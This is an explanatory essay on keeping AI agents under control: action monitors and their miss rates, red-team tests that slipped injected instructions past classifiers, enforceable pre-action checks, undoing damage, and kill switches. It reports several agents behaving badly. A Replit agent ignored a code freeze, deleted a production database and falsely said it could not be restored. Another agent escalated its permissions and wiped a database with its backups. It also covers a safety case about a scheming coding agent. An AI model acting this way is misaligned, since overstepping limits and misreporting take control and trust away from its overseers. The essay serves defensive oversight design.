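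Monitors can also improve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across the attacks it had seen and a separate set it had not. Anthropic warns against reading 7 per cent as the rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

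Trajectory Labs, a testing company, hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but even with the permission checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09 per cent. The result therefore doesn't measure how well the monitor works, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves and left it almost nothing to catch.

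### Probability of failure on demand

Safety engineers summarise the reliability of a trip as its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when something calls on it. The one-in-a-hundred figure for the pressure trip in Goteti's example was a probability of this kind. Much of it comes from faults that nobody notices while the equipment sits idle. If such faults occur at a rate λ per year and engineers test and repair the equipment every *T* years, the average probability of failure is roughly

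λ*T* ÷ 2.

A valve that sticks once in 50 years and is tested every year has a probability of 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.01, of being stuck when it is needed. Testing it every three months would reduce that to 0.0025.

Equipment faults may account for the smaller share of an AI monitor's failures. OpenAI lists "system reliability" separately from accuracy and puts it above 99.9 per cent for both of its monitors, yet the reasoning monitor missed 16 per cent of the hard cases. Frequent tests will find a monitor that has crashed, but they will find a classifier that misreads "clean up the PR" only if they include that kind of case.

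The obvious remedy is a second monitor. If each of two monitors misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, a 5 per cent slice of harmful actions that neither can recognise. Each monitor then misses about 5.3 per cent of the remaining actions, and the share that gets past both is

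0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

The second monitor cuts the misses from 10 to 5.3 per cent, but adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring them below 5 per cent. Reliability engineers call misses that come from a shared blind spot common-cause failures.

In Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. Testers had refused 13.6 per cent of the commands overall, so if their misses were independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught 6. Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The count is small, but the shortfall suggests that some commands look harmless to both people and software.

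Anthropic tries to reduce the overlap between the agent and its monitor by using a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has opened. A persuasive excuse or a hostile web page therefore can't mislead the classifier directly. But when the agent is about to cancel a job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

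Limiting what the monitor sees in this way creates another blind spot. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for those exact commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. Neither command's wording revealed the damage, so a second classifier reading the same words would probably have allowed both.

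How a designer connects two monitors matters as much as how different they are. In both companies' two-step designs, an action is blocked only if both steps flag it, so either step can let a harmful action through. OpenAI's figures of 96 and 83.8 per cent come from different test cases, but if they applied to the same content and the errors were independent, the pair would catch about 80 per cent, less than either does alone. This design reduces false alarms and cost. To reduce misses, either monitor must be able to block an action alone, which brings back the false alarms of both. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested ChatGPT agent, found three partial ways around its defences. In its report of the work, OpenAI noted that heavy reliance on monitoring makes it a potential single point of failure.

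### Systems that were harmful from the start

The CUSUM test compares a system's present behaviour with its behaviour during a normal period. Two government systems had no normal period because they did harm from their first day. Both used fixed rules rather than AI agents.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so a person who had worked for part of that time and then claimed benefits seemed to have hidden income. The agency often sent its questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, and the software could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed money, plus interest, and the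 agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Later reviews by the agency found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong. Staff had played some part in a further 22,589 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong, bringing the total to about 44,000 false findings. Human involvement helped, but staff were often working from the same misleading records.

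People who appealed, their lawyers, reporters, and a federal lawsuit in April 2015 exposed the errors. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings later that year. By then it had taken people's wages and tax refunds, and some of them had gone bankrupt. The state paid back about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million in a settlement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut on a larger scale. From 2016 the government compared welfare records with annual tax data and averaged each person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. A person might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, while correctly claiming benefits. Averaging gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appeared to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. People then had to disprove the resulting debt,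 sometimes with payslips from years before.

The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A jump like that might have set off an alarm in another system, but this scheme was meant to produce it. In early 2017 officials acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing. The officials did not count these cases as errors because they described the letters as requests for information.

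People detected the fault early, but for more than three years they had no way to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. In 2017 members of a review tribunal set aside debts because an average did not prove them, but the department did not appeal, the rulings stayed unpublished and the method stayed in use. It ended through a test case in the Federal Court, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

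The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this, which it repaid. It also agreed to pay compensation of A$112 million in a first settlement and a further A$475 million in 2025. A royal commission, which reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

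A small audit would have exposed MiDAS quickly. If the agency had picked ten automatic fraud findings at random in the first month and investigated each by hand, it could have expected to find eight or nine wrong. The chance that all ten were correct would have been less than one in a hundred million. In Lorden's terms, an audit works because a full investigation gives far more information per case than a pattern in the software's output.

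Robodebt needed another kind of audit, one that checked whether the law allowed an average to establish a debt. That required a standard from outside the scheme. An inspector who checked only whether the software had averaged the income correctly would have found that it usually had.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) describe a possible harm that, unlike Robodebt, has no launch date and no office that could end it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. As AI systems take over more of these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to serve human interests.

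In this account, no AI system has to malfunction or seize power. A company may replace its staff just to keep up with competitors, and each replacement can look reasonable on its own. The effects reinforce one another, since companies that depend less on workers may use their wealth to shape laws, and a state that depends less on its citizens' taxes has less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

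An alarm is badly suited to a gradual loss of human control because there is no onset to detect. No one can say where the point of no return lies, so no one can check whether a shutdown would come in time. It is also unclear what a shutdown would turn off, because hospitals, banks and ministries may depend on the AI systems by the time the loss is obvious.

The premise is open to doubt, since voters can tax and regulate companies that no longer employ them, and people who own shares or receive public payments can keep some economic power without working. But these protections depend on people using their influence while they still have it, so even someone who finds the argument too pessimistic has a reason to watch for the change.

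Detecting a change this gradual requires tracking trends over years, which is slower than an alarm. Governments could track the share of national income that goes to workers, or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation, and could regularly audit whether an institution can still do its work without the software. Kulveit and colleagues also call for measures of human influence. If a yearly indicator falls by half a point a year and also varies at random by about one point, it takes around six annual figures before the trend is twice its standard error. That delay would make the indicator useless for the invoice agent, but it is tolerable for a change that takes decades.

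Permission rules in Claude Code are a small example of such an indicator. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and according to Anthropic the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Any one rule may have been a sensible way to save time, but the trend showed that users were giving up manual review months before auto mode became the default. Anthropic cited the trend as a reason for the change.

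An indicator also needs a response agreed on in advance. A government that publishes the workers' share of income every year can watch it fall for a decade and attribute each year's figure to some other cause. It could instead commit to a public inquiry once the share falls below a stated level. The level would be a political choice, and the inquiry would need members whose jobs and information do not depend on the systems they are investigating.

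## Checking actions before they happen, and actions that cannot be undone

An agent can make a payment or delete a file in seconds, so to prevent a harmful action, a company has to check it before the agent carries it out. The check must be able to block the action, and what the agent has done up to that point must show that the action is wrong. Computer scientists have worked out which rules can be enforced this way, and their results explain why some harms get past even a monitor that never makes a mistake.

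### Rules that a halt can enforce

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and much of the access control in operating systems work this way. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. Each run of the program complies or fails to comply on its own, without comparison with other possible runs.
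2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right.
3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

The second condition is there because the monitor has no information about the future. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a breach through and rely on the next step to repair it. Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three conditions a safety property, and often paraphrase it as "nothing bad happens".

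One such rule forbids the invoice agent to pay a changed account until an employee has confirmed the change by phone. The monitor records each supplier as confirmed or unconfirmed. A new account number switches the haulage firm to unconfirmed, and a confirming phone call to the firm switches it back. If the agent orders a payment while the firm is unconfirmed, the monitor terminates the agent before the order reaches the bank, which keeps the money from the fraudster without the monitor having to detect fraud.

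A rule against leaking secrets is harder to enforce because it fails the first condition. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and we can't tell that from one run. A monitor can instead enforce a cruder rule, such as Schneider's example of a ban on sending any message after the program has read a file, but this also blocks many harmless messages.

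Halting a program also cannot make it take an action that is needed. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid the seller's program to do anything except deliver the service, but the program can still stop and deliver nothing. Similarly, a company can halt the invoice agent to keep money from going to a thief, but halting it won't get an honest supplier paid.

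Even when a rule is enforceable, someone has to find every route to the forbidden action. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and some hidden, and the rule has to cover them all. If the invoice agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, a monitor on its payment tool misses any payment it makes there. The agent must also have no way to alter the monitor or its records.

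### Holding an action back

Many monitors can do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata*, a report from Princeton University, describes monitors that can also suppress an action while the program keeps running, or insert an action of their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that such monitors can enforce some rules that no monitor limited to halting can.

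Suppose every payment must have a matching entry in the company's ledger, and the agent always orders the payment before writing the entry. The agent breaks the rule when it orders the payment and repairs the breach when it writes the entry. A halting monitor must either stop the agent at every payment or let payments through with no guarantee that an entry will follow. An editing monitor can hold the payment order while signalling to the agent that it has gone through. The monitor releases the payment and the entry together once the agent writes the entry, and doesn't release the payment if the agent never writes one.

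Ligatti and colleagues call the rules this method can enforce "infinite renewal properties". An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to compliance. They also require that a computer can check any finite run and that doing nothing counts as compliance. The method works for the ledger rule if the agent enters each payment in the ledger before ordering the next. But if the agent always orders another payment before entering the previous one, at least one payment is always without an entry, and a monitor that has to keep the actions in order would never release anything.

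The method also fails when an action has to reach the outside world before the agent can continue. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot hold back an email until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because the recipient cannot reply to an email that has not been sent. The invoice agent has the same problem if each ledger entry needs the bank's confirmation number, which the bank issues only after receiving the order.

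### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Schneider's monitor also depends on being able to stop the next step, and some steps are outside its control. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore divides actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. If a controllable action would break the rule, the monitor terminates the program first. If an action it can only observe breaks the rule, the monitor detects the breach but cannot prevent it.

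Their simplest example of an uncontrollable event is the tick of a clock. One of their rules forbids anyone to log in for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can't control the failure or the clock, but it can enforce this rule because only a login would break it, and it can block logins. Another rule requires the system to fulfill a user's request within three units of time. Here the clock tick itself breaks the rule, so the monitor can only detect that the deadline has passed. Schneider had noticed the same problem with time limits, and pointed out that it disappears if the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, since a monitor can stop a program from taking more steps.

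The same test sorts rules for the invoice agent:

| Rule | Event that breaks it | Can the company's monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing to a supplier for three days after an email with new bank details | The payment order | Yes, by blocking the order |
| Pay every invoice within 30 days | The end of day 30 | No, since halting the agent leaves the invoice unpaid |
| No instant transfer may settle in a thief's account | Settlement by the bank | No, it only receives notice afterwards |

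If an editing monitor enforces the 30-day rule by paying overdue invoices itself, it can also send money to a false account, so the company needs a check on the monitor.

When a monitor can observe a harm but not block it, preventing the harm requires a rule for an earlier step that can be controlled. The company cannot enforce the settlement rule in the table, but it can replace it with the phone-call rule, which it can enforce when the agent orders the payment. The phone-call rule is stricter because it also delays payments to honest suppliers who have changed banks.

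Which events are controllable depends on who runs the monitor. The bank can stop a settlement but the company can't, so a check at the bank could prevent a loss that a far more sophisticated monitor at the company could only detect.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The consequences of a harmful action that gets past a check depend on whether anyone can undo it. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, for example by recovering a deleted file from a backup. It is compensable if a later action can make up for its effect without erasing it. It is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect in time with the means available.

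Compensation has a precise meaning in database research. A database often treats a group of changes as a single transaction, so that either all of them happen or none do. A long transaction holds on to records that shorter ones need and delays them. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. The database system guarantees that either every step succeeds or it runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done. For a saga that fails after its third step, the sequence is

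*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁,

where each *C* compensates the *T* with the same number. Other users can see the effect of each step as soon as it is complete, so they may already have acted on it by the time the compensation runs.

An agent that arranges a delivery might work through these steps:

| Step | Compensating step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve $1,000 in the budget | Release the $1,000 | Nothing |
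| Pay the haulage firm | Get a refund | A bank fee and some days without the money |
| Email the driver the warehouse alarm code | Change the code | Anything a thief took before the change |

A refund compensates for a payment because the money returned is worth the same as the money paid. But it's only possible if the recipient agrees or a bank can force the return. An honest haulage firm will send back money it received by mistake, but a fraudster won't, so the refund fails when the company most needs it.

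Once somebody has read a secret, nothing can make them forget it. Vanlightly makes this point in *Remediation*, a blog post on recovering from agents' mistakes, using the example of an email that reaches the wrong person. If the email contains an alarm code, the company can change the code and make the old one useless. If it contains a customer's medical history, the company has nothing to change. An apology or a payment may help the customer, but the recipient still has the information.

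### How the surroundings decide what can be undone

A command that is harmless in one company can do serious damage in another. Deleting a database can be undone only if the company has a recent copy somewhere else. A payment can be reversed until the bank settles it, and after that it can be compensated for if the recipient cooperates. An email can be stopped while it waits in an outbox. If a developer writes one list of "irreversible commands" for every customer, the list will therefore be wrong for some of them.

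Recovery methods have to be in place before the accident. Vanlightly suggests methods that databases already use, such as recording every operation in a log before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, adding corrections without overwriting the original, and storing backups that a program can read but not change. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a commercial product from the security company Rubrik that takes snapshots of files and databases so that a customer can roll back what an agent did. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

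Restoring a snapshot also loses any data recorded since it was taken. If a company takes one every midnight and an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the restored copy lacks fifteen hours of orders. Hourly snapshots would limit the loss to an hour but use more storage. The company could recover the missing orders from a log of operations, provided the agent didn't delete the log too.

Leaving the repair to the agent that caused the damage is risky. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder, relying on the same false record that the folder had been created. A check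 that the folder existed, made before the first move, would have prevented the loss.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing. The agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data, and then replied that a rollback was impossible. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

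Replit's spokesman told IT Brew that the data was restored from checkpoints and that the agent had made up the claim that it could not be restored. The company then changed the agent so that it searches Replit's documentation before answering questions about restoring data. This should help the next user recover lost data, but it does not prevent another deletion.

A pre-action check could have stopped the deletion, because "no changes to the production database during a freeze" is enforceable in Schneider's sense. The monitor only needs to store whether a freeze is in force, and it can refuse any database command that would break the rule. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to a language model, which could fail to follow it. The same rule, enforced by the software that passes commands to the database, would have prevented the deletion if the agent had no other route to the data.

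*Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the second deletion, which Bill McDermott, the chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, described in a speech. He said an agent ran into a credential error, gained wider permissions and deleted a company's entire production database in nine seconds, including customer records, reservations and every backup. The article does not mention any recovery. McDermott told the story to promote a product with a "kill switch", so someone closer to the event needs to confirm the details. Lemkin's experience is also a reason to be careful with early statements that data is permanently lost.

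If the nine-second figure is right, a kill switch would have been of little use. A ServiceNow executive demonstrated one on stage by responding to a simulated alert with a single button press, which revoked an agent's permissions. In the real case, a person would have had to notice an alert, understand it and press the button within nine seconds. Even the automatic trip in the invoice agent's timetable, at 8 minutes, would have come 471 seconds too late.

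Three safeguards set up in advance could have changed the outcome. Requiring a person to approve any deletion of production data would have made the agent wait, though the person might have approved it. Making deletions permanent only after seven days would have given the staff a week to notice instead of nine seconds. Backups under a separate account that the agent could not reach would have survived even if nobody was paying attention.

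### What each remedy costs

We can make a rough comparison using the hundred $1,000 invoices from the haulage firm. In the table, we assume the fraudster has emailed the new bank details and nobody discovers the fraud by other means for a week.

| Remedy | Loss after a week | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | None until something goes wrong |
| A person approves each payment | Nothing, or up to $100,000 if they approve without checking | 100 decisions |
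| The agent has no permission to change account numbers | Nothing, unless an employee enters the false number | An employee handles every change |
| The agent pays one invoice and waits for the firm to confirm receipt | $1,000 | A few days' delay |
| Each payment waits three days before it leaves | $100,000, since nobody notices in time | Three days' delay |
| A limit of $5,000 a day | $35,000 | 20 days to clear an honest queue of this size |

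Approval works best when requests are rare and the person asked knows the answer. IT Brew describes a scheduling agent that the consultant CJ Combs helped a company install. The agent sometimes risked booking a meeting with the wrong person, so Combs had it show the proposed meeting and ask for confirmation. A salesperson can usually see at a glance whether the name is right. An employee who has to approve a hundred payments, at two minutes each, spends three hours and twenty minutes on them and may well stop reading, as the testers of Claude Code did after fifty prompts. The request also needs to show anything unusual. A request to pay a haulage firm $1,000 looks correct if the name and amount are correct, but a note that the account number changed yesterday gives the employee a reason to phone and check.

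Narrow permissions leave an agent with no means of carrying out an excluded action, even if nobody is watching and a classifier would miss it. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends letting agents coordinate the work while fixed scripts carry out critical tasks, such as deleting dormant accounts. A script uses set credentials and known steps, records what it changed and can write an "undo file" with the original state. But it handles only the cases its author foresaw, and employees have to do the rest. Permissions also can't exclude an action that is part of the job. An invoice agent has to be able to make payments, so if an employee enters a fraudster's account number, the agent can send the money with the permissions it already has.

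Staged execution carries out a small part of an action first and continues only if the result is right. If a company makes a small first payment to a haulage firm, it has to check that the firm received it by calling a number it already holds, since a fraudster would also confirm receipt by email. For a cleaning company, Combs added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store and alerts an employee, who can undo a change that would overwrite a good record. Holding a change for review can lose more work than the delay alone. If an agent makes forty further changes while the first one is waiting, and the employee rejects the first, someone has to find out which of the forty depended on it.

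With delayed deletion, the system hides data immediately but keeps it for a set period, during which anyone with the right permission can restore it. A company that deletes 50 gigabytes a day and keeps them for a week needs 350 gigabytes of extra storage, which costs little compared with losing a customer database. The delay is less desirable when a customer has asked the company to erase personal data. It is also useless if the agent can shorten the period or erase the hidden data, or if nobody looks for the missing data in time. The three-day wait in the table fails because nobody looks in time.

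A spending limit caps the loss even if the monitor doesn't recognise the fraud. It is easy to enforce, since the monitor only has to keep a running total and refuse any payment that would exceed the limit. A limit that cannot block payments, like Knight Capital's, gives no protection. The limit must also cover the agents' combined spending, because twenty agents with limits of $5,000 a day each can still lose $100,000 a day between them. If an agent can erase a database with one command, a limit on deletions has to count records rather than commands. To avoid delaying payments to honest suppliers for 20 days, the company could apply a low limit only to accounts that have changed recently.

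A quick stop can prevent more loss than a check before each action. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code missed 17 per cent of the dangerous actions in one test. Suppose a check on payments misses the same share of false accounts, and a false account is due to receive a hundred payments of $1,000 each. The check blocks all the payments if it recognises the account and none if it doesn't, so the expected loss is $17,000. A stop after the tenth payment that fails one time in a hundred has an expected loss of $10,900. Using both reduces the expected loss to 0.17 × $10,900, or about $1,850, if they fail independently.

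This comparison holds because the fraud consists of many small payments. If a single command deletes the whole database, stopping the system after its first action is too late to prevent any of the harm. Only checking the command beforehand or delaying permanent deletion can help.

### Reviewing code before it joins the product

Code written by an AI agent is well suited to checking in advance, because a proposed change does not affect a product until the company merges it into the main codebase. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the paper's example, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write part of the robots' software. The safety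 case has to show that the chance of three months' use causing unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000, counting a single death as unacceptable. The paper works out in detail the part of the case about scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions.

One claim in the case is that RobotCorp will take the agent down once it has confirmed that the agent is scheming. Barrett and colleagues object that detection and take-down take time, and the harmful code may already have reached a robot by then. They answer this by putting the check before the merge. The agent's code can't be merged until it has passed review, so a longer review only delays the merge. In Basin's terms, RobotCorp has found a controllable action that comes before the harm.

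In the case assumed here, the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, can read the whole review process, and can split a harmful function across several changes. The review therefore can't depend on a person outwitting the agent. Software blocks any change that does not correspond to an approved requirement. Several automated tools then examine the code on machines that the agent cannot alter, and another check covers the agent's changes together to detect behaviour that no single change reveals. Two people review safety-relevant changes without first seeing the agent's explanation.

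This answers the objection about timing, but only for harmful code that the review catches. A slow review now reduces productivity rather than safety, so safety depends entirely on the catch rate. In the case, the required rate is an unspecified value, *E*, and the evidence for it is still "to be gathered". The check for functions split across several changes has no established precedent, so there is no track record for predicting how well it would work. Barrett and colleagues therefore present the case as a reason to fund more work on the controls, and do not claim that the agent is ready for use.

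Some harmful code will also be detected only after it is merged, for instance when a later change reveals its purpose. RobotCorp would then suspend the agent, trace everything it had contributed since the last verified version, and remove that code from every build until someone had rechecked it. The original objection still applies to the period between the merge and this removal, when the harmful code is in the builds.

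If the model is updated during the three-month period, the new version may be better at evading a review that was adequate for its predecessor. The case therefore limits its claim to a particular model version, set of tools and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but not merge it until the company has repeated its tests.

The merge check also covers only harm caused through the product's code. An agent that can reach RobotCorp's finance system might spend money without merging anything. Such actions are a separate route in the case, one not yet worked out in detail. The check doesn't help either when the approved requirement is wrong, because the agent's code can then match the requirement and still be dangerous.

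Code in robots that customers have already bought is the hardest case, because suspending the agent does not change it. Barrett and colleagues accept that take-down is not enough here. After a confirmed detection, RobotCorp would audit every released version that contains the agent's work and recall robots if a version failed. Until the recall reached a robot, protection would come from limits built into its hardware, such as a cap on physical output that no software can override.

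## What continues after an AI system is switched off

If RobotCorp suspends its coding agent, the robots in customers' factories keep running the code the agent wrote. Emergency stops also fell short in three well-known industrial accidents. At Fukushima Daiichi, the stop worked, but the nuclear fuel kept producing heat. At Macondo, gas had already risen past the safety valves when the crew closed them. At Chernobyl, the stop itself raised the reactor's power.

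### Fukushima Daiichi, 11 March 2011

When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan at 14:46, the three reactors then running at the plant shut down automatically, as their designers intended. Control rods ended the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of split atoms in the fuel are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, which no control rod can stop. Engineers often estimate this decay heat with the Way–Wigner formula,

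*P* ÷ *P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)],

where *P*₀ is the power before shutdown, *T* is the number of seconds the reactor had been running and *t* is the number of seconds since it stopped. Unit 1 produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. After a year's running, the formula gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 88 MW |
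| 1 hour | 1.1% | 15 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 6.5 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 3.5 MW |

Fifteen megawatts of heat boils away about 24 tonnes of water an hour, so the plant still needed cooling, and most of its cooling needed electricity. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid. Diesel generators took over, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded nearly all of them. Simulations by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency suggest that damage to Unit 1's fuel began as early as four or five hours after the tsunami. All three cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and more than 164,000 people had to leave their homes.

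In 2012, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima disaster man-made, because the operator and the regulators had failed to prepare for a tsunami they knew was possible. Unit 1 had a backup condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. The government's own investigation committee found that the condenser's control logic treated a loss of power as a possible broken pipe and commanded its valves to close. Closing a valve when power is lost makes Goteti's chemical plant safer, but at Unit 1 it cut off the cooling. Staff believed for hours that the condenser was working.

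Work started by an AI agent can similarly continue after the agent is shut down. Suppose the invoice agent has set up a standing order at the bank to pay the haulage firm every Friday. Ending the agent's program does not cancel the order, and may remove the only program that was keeping track of it. Unlike decay heat, which falls by itself, the payments continue undiminished until someone cancels the order.

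### Macondo, 20 April 2010

Macondo was a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, under about 1,500 metres of water. On the seabed stood a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and shears for closing the well in an emergency. A pipe called the riser led from there up to the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon. BP's internal investigation reconstructed the evening as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
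| 20:52 | Oil and gas begin to flow into the well |
| 21:38 | They pass the blowout preventer and enter the riser |
| 21:41 | The crew starts to close the preventer |
| 21:49 | The gas explodes on the rig |

The Deepwater Horizon crew acted 49 minutes after oil and gas began flowing into the well, but only about 3 minutes after the flow had passed the blowout preventer. By then, even a perfect seal would have left gas expanding as it rose through the riser. The explosion killed 11 workers. Oil escaped for 87 days, and a US court later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels.

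The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the shears in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer probably closed on the night of the accident in 2010. But the blowout had buckled the pipe inside and pushed it off center, so the blades punctured it without sealing the well.

The crew could still choose where to send the gas above the blowout preventer. They sent the flow to a separator on the rig, but it was too much for the separator to handle. The presidential commission on the spill found that sending the flow overboard would have reduced the risk of ignition, though it might not have prevented the explosion.

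A payment order that has reached the bank is like the gas in the riser. Stopping the agent no longer affects it, so the company needs a way to stop the payment at the bank, such as a phone line staffed at night. If the agent has sent an email with confidential data, the mail server can sometimes pull back the message before the recipient opens it.

### Chernobyl, 26 April 1986

The operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were running a test at about 200 megawatts of heat, a sixteenth of full power, and had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. The upper part of each rod slowed the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Below it hung a length of graphite, and below the graphite was about 1.25 metres of water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so when a rod started down from the top, its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core and sped up the reaction there before the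 absorbing part had gone far enough to compensate.

At 01:23:40 an operator at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in. Within about 3 seconds alarms showed the power climbing steeply, and the reactor exploded a few seconds later. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, first blamed the Chernobyl accident mostly on the operators. In its revised report of 1992, the group gave much more weight to the reactor's design and judged that the emergency insertion of the control rods may well have been the decisive factor. Tests at a similar plant in Lithuania had shown in 1983 that inserting the rods could initially increase the power. This effect wasn't enough to destroy a reactor by itself, but the Chernobyl reactor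 was already unstable at low power, and steam bubbles in its cooling water increased the reaction further. If more rods had already been partly inserted, pressing the emergency shutdown button would have reduced the power.

A company needs to test its kill switch in the conditions in which someone is likely to use it, such as when an agent is halfway through a payment. A test on an idle agent won't show what happens then. When Knight Capital's engineers tried to stop a malfunction by removing new code from seven healthy servers, they activated Power Peg, the old code causing the problem, on those servers as well.

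### What outlives the agent's process

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* uses the term "harness" for the software that connects an agent's model to its files, accounts and tools. The model and the harness often run in different places, with the harness on a customer's computers and the model in its developer's data centre. Ending the harness's process (the running program) stops that agent from issuing new commands. Several other things remain:

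| What remains | Example with the invoice agent | What ends or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued jobs | Payments waiting for another program to send them | Emptying the queue |
| Instructions already sent | A payment order at the bank | Cancellation by the bank, if it's in time |
| Sub-agents, which the agent has started | One that answers emails from suppliers | Stopping each one |
| Scheduled tasks | A script that runs at midnight | Deleting it from the schedule |
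| Credentials | A key to the accounting system | Revocation or expiry |
| Changed records | The fraudster's account number | Restoring the right number |
| Other running copies | A second agent at a branch office | Stopping each copy where it runs |

An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It also notes that a model provider's control over its own service doesn't extend to copies that other people run.

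An AI agent's credentials can keep working after they are revoked. To save time, some services accept any access token that has a valid digital signature and has not expired, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. If the agent receives a one-hour token at 2:50 and the company revokes its access at 3:00, these services will accept the token until 3:50. Any person or sub-agent with a copy of the token can also use it until then.

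Changed records are easy to overlook because they do nothing visible. Suppose the company stops the agent after forty fraudulent payments and has an employee pay the other sixty invoices by hand. If the records still list the thief's account number, the employee will send the thief another $60,000.

### The NCSC's advice of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without permission. It is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC said that stopping the AI process may not be enough,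 and that an organisation may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

Cutting the link to the model stops further decisions from reaching the harness. However, the harness may still finish a command it has already received, and an ordinary script that the agent wrote earlier can keep running without the model. Restricting the network limits both the command and the script, provided they run inside the restricted area.

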